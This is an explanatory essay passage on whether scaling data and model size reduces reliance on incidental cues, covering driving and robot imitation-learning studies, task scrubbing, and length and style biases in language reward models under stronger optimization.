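Studies of driving disagree about how far scale helps. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) finds that the error in predicting recorded paths falls as a power law with the amount of data. But when the policies drive, their performance does not keep improving indefinitely as data is added. The paper attributes their poor compliance with traffic rules to limits of imitation learning such as causal confusion. That is plausible, but the policies could also comply poorly because the recordings barely cover rare situations.

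*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports more encouraging results. As pretraining computation increased, failures in simulated driving also fell as a power law. The researchers concluded that accuracy on recordings can be a good guide to driving performance. They say earlier studies found little connection between the two because those studies compared different models, whereas this one compared different sizes within one series.

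Both findings can be right. Models in the same series all receive the same inputs, so better predictions may mostly reflect better perception. Adding a new input can instead improve predictions by giving the policy a cue, as the drawing of the car's recent path seems to have done in Grand Theft Auto.

Neither study shows that more demonstrations make driving worse. But the total number of failures can fall even if scale does not reduce one kind of failure. Suppose the total drops from 100 to 40, but the inertia problem, in which a stopped car stays stopped, causes 20 failures both times. Its share then rises from a fifth to half. To find out whether scale reduces causal confusion, researchers would have to count those failures separately.

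### Larger and better pretrained models

In the water-pouring task of *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, enlarging the pretrained network that processes images raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then 0.90. Without pretraining, the largest network scored only 0.03. Enlarging the part that produces the actions did not help, with scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83. Perception was apparently what limited performance, which fits the calculation with the pedestrian detector.

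High scores on standard tests don't guarantee this kind of robustness. In results Kim and colleagues collected for their work on DILL, two large robot models succeeded on more than 95 percent of a simulated benchmark's tasks. When the camera was changed, their success rates fell to 10.4 and 1.8 percent. But a policy can fail under an unfamiliar view for many reasons, so a crossed test is more informative.

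In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested several robot models that they had trained on the same demonstrations. Each of the two tasks had its own viewpoint. The table shows how often each model did the task matching the viewpoint instead of the one in the instruction, and how often it succeeded. The last two columns show the same measures after training with task scrubbing, the remedy they propose.

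| Model | Followed the viewpoint | Succeeded | Followed the viewpoint, with scrubbing | Succeeded, with scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 73% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 45% | 4% | 0% | 64% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 28% | 28% |

SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5, yet it was the only one of the three that never followed the viewpoint. Gerigk and colleagues also tried replacing SmolVLA's backbone, the pretrained network that processes images and text. Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark results of the replacements, but the robot policy built on it often followed the viewpoint and rarely succeeded. They conclude that neither the backbone's size nor its general performance predicts robustness.

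This counts against the idea that a larger model solves the problem by itself, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. The models differ in their pretraining data and in which parts the researchers trained, and none was tested in more than one size. SmolVLA's advantage is also smaller than the zero suggests, because it avoided the wrong task but usually failed at the right one too. On a real robot, when both the color of a cup and the background were correlated with the task, it followed these cues in 27.5 percent of crossed trials.

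Pretraining on robot actions also seems to matter, but it does not always prevent a model from following an incidental cue. In a second simulator, where the cue was the background color, SmolVLA never followed the color, but the same model always did when it started with an untrained action component. π0 and π0.5 also had such pretraining and followed the color every time. Gerigk and colleagues did not test Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.7, which combines broader data with changes to the model and training.

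### How the cue reaches the action

To find out why the models differ, Gerigk and colleagues looked at the internal activity that leads to an action. They averaged this activity for each of the two pairs of task and viewpoint from training, which gave them two reference points. They then combined images from one pair with the instruction from the other and calculated what they call the action margin:

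m = (distance to the reference with the same instruction − distance to the reference with the same viewpoint) / distance between the references

If the new activity is 3 units from the reference with the same instruction and 1 unit from the reference with the same viewpoint, and the references are 4 units apart, m is 0.5. A positive value means the viewpoint has more influence than the instruction. An engineer can calculate m from training images without running the robot. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the rank correlation between m and the rate of following the viewpoint was 0.83, but these combinations come from only seven models, so the correlation may be weaker for other models.

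They then blocked the part of the network that produces actions from using the images, the instruction or another input, one layer at a time, and measured how m changed. In all the models they examined, the images pushed the activity in early layers toward the viewpoint's task. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed it back in later layers. In the models that followed the viewpoint more, this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction. A model can therefore detect the cue and still be robust if later processing gives the instruction enough influence.

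Task scrubbing tries to increase the instruction's influence on the policy during training. A small added network learns to identify the task from the image features alone, while the image-processing part learns to make this difficult, much like the method Wen and colleagues used against copying past actions. As a result, the features keep changing and are an unreliable guide to the task, so the policy learns to use the instruction instead. The features still contain information about the task, since a simple classifier trained afterward could recover it.

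Simply penalizing attention to images worked less well. With the penalty, the instruction had over 90 percent of the combined influence on π0's internal activity, by the researchers' measure, but π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68 percent of crossed trials.

Scrubbing lowered π0.5's success on the familiar pairs from 66 to 45 percent, and in one of three training runs the model still followed the viewpoint about 90 percent of the time. The researchers also chose the strength of scrubbing for each model partly by results on crossed trials, which an engineer can't do without knowing which cue to test for. The experiments covered only two tasks.

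The method would also miss the woman's habit of using her left hand. If she uses it for every chore, the habit gives no information about which chore she is doing, so the added network can't use it and the image features aren't trained to leave it out.

### A stylistic cue across reward-model sizes

The effect of model size is easier to isolate in language reward models. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as the preferences. They tracked how strongly each model's choices correlated with answer length.

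They used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is about 0.2 for the voters if the longer answer wins 60 percent of the pairs, and about 0.4 for a model that picks the longer answer in 70 percent. In general, the models' coefficients fell with more data and larger size but stayed above the voters'.

The order in which the models learned helps explain the decline. Early in training, they were right on 82 percent of pairs when voters preferred the longer answer but only 57 percent when voters preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second kept rising. The models seem to have learned the common pattern quickly and used the remaining data to learn the exceptions. There were many such exceptions, whereas the woman had only one right-handed recording.

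Because votes are noisy, the remaining gap doesn't quite establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely too much on style. Suppose the better answer is longer in 65 percent of pairs and voters pick the worse answer 20 percent of the time, regardless of length. The voters' coefficient is then 0.18, but a model that always picked the better answer would have a coefficient of 0.30 without using length at all. The decline with size is stronger evidence than the gap, and the models' selections support it. When the models chose the best of 256 answers, their choices became shorter with more training, and the largest model chose shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter model.

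With more data, the models' errors soon stopped falling or even grew on tests based on crowd ratings or GPT-4's judgments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the crowd raters and GPT-4 favor longer answers than StackExchange's voters do. If so, scale brought the models closer to one community's preferences, including any conventions its members share.

Reliance on other cues may not shrink with better models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines whether reward models favor answers that resemble the writing of particular language models. The effect was about as large in top current reward models as in an older, weaker one. On average, it accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers, but for some language models it accounted for between 4 and 16 percent. In the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues, too, larger reward networks helped reliably in only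 one case.

### Optimizing harder

Even a small remaining bias matters more under stronger optimization. Suppose a reward equals an answer's quality plus half its amount of jargon, and the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest-reward answer out of 4 gives, on average, 0.46 standard deviations more jargon than usual. Choosing from 256 raises this to 1.26. Quality also rises, from 0.92 to 2.53 standard deviations above average, so users may be happy with the result until the jargon makes the answers hard to read.

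Reducing the weight on jargon helps, but optimization can then exploit other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens when a reward relies on several correlated features that are each partly informative about quality. A correction can also remove something people want. The paper cites work in which two methods of reducing the preference for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted a longer answer.

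Optimization may also make a model's answers more alike. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the trained language models' answers converged in style whichever of the two types of judge supplied the training signal. Even a slight preference by the judges for one way of writing could cause this.

### Scale and human habits

The closest evidence on human habits comes from Shi and colleagues, who studied how people differ when they operate robots remotely to record demonstrations. Operators take different paths to an object and move at different speeds, partly out of habit. Shi and colleagues found that these differences can confuse a policy. A version of their model that removes variation in speed but keeps variation in paths performed 15 percent better, a gain they equate with using 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

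They decided in advance that speed was noise and that paths were meaningful strategies. This may be sensible for moving blocks, but speed matters when someone pours slowly to avoid splashing. The method would also keep the woman's left-handed lift, because using a different hand changes the path.

Too much variety in the demonstrated movements can also make a policy less successful. In *Geometric Entropy* (2026), three people recorded demonstrations with five levels of variety in the shape of the movement. As variety increased, the success of one type of policy first rose and then fell. With too little variety, the policy could not recover from small deviations, while too much made the right movement ambiguous. The best level of variety was lower when there were more demonstrations.

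This gives companies with large datasets a reason to make their operators work alike, which can turn a personal habit into a convention. If every operator has to lift the kettle with the left hand, the robot may learn the task sooner, but the data no longer contain any evidence that the right hand would also work. Demonstrations from more varied people should help with personal habits but not with shared conventions, as in the comparison of the woman with her neighbors.

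None of these scaling studies tests that directly. They score whether the robot completes the task, so a left-handed pour that fills the cup gets full marks. In a suitable test, researchers would train policies on recordings from 1, 10 and 100 left-handed people, then on recordings from the same numbers of people with mixed habits. They would block the left-handed lift each time and measure how often the robot switches hands. They would also ask the people beforehand whether they mind which hand the robot uses. They could repeat the test with several sizes of one pretrained model. Such models have learned from a great deal of text, some of which presumably treats the choice of hand as a habit and the order of milk and tea as a custom. That knowledge might supply the assumptions about people that their recorded behavior lacks. But the model would have to use it when learning from the recordings,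 and the crossed tests show that robot models often fail to use even a plain instruction.
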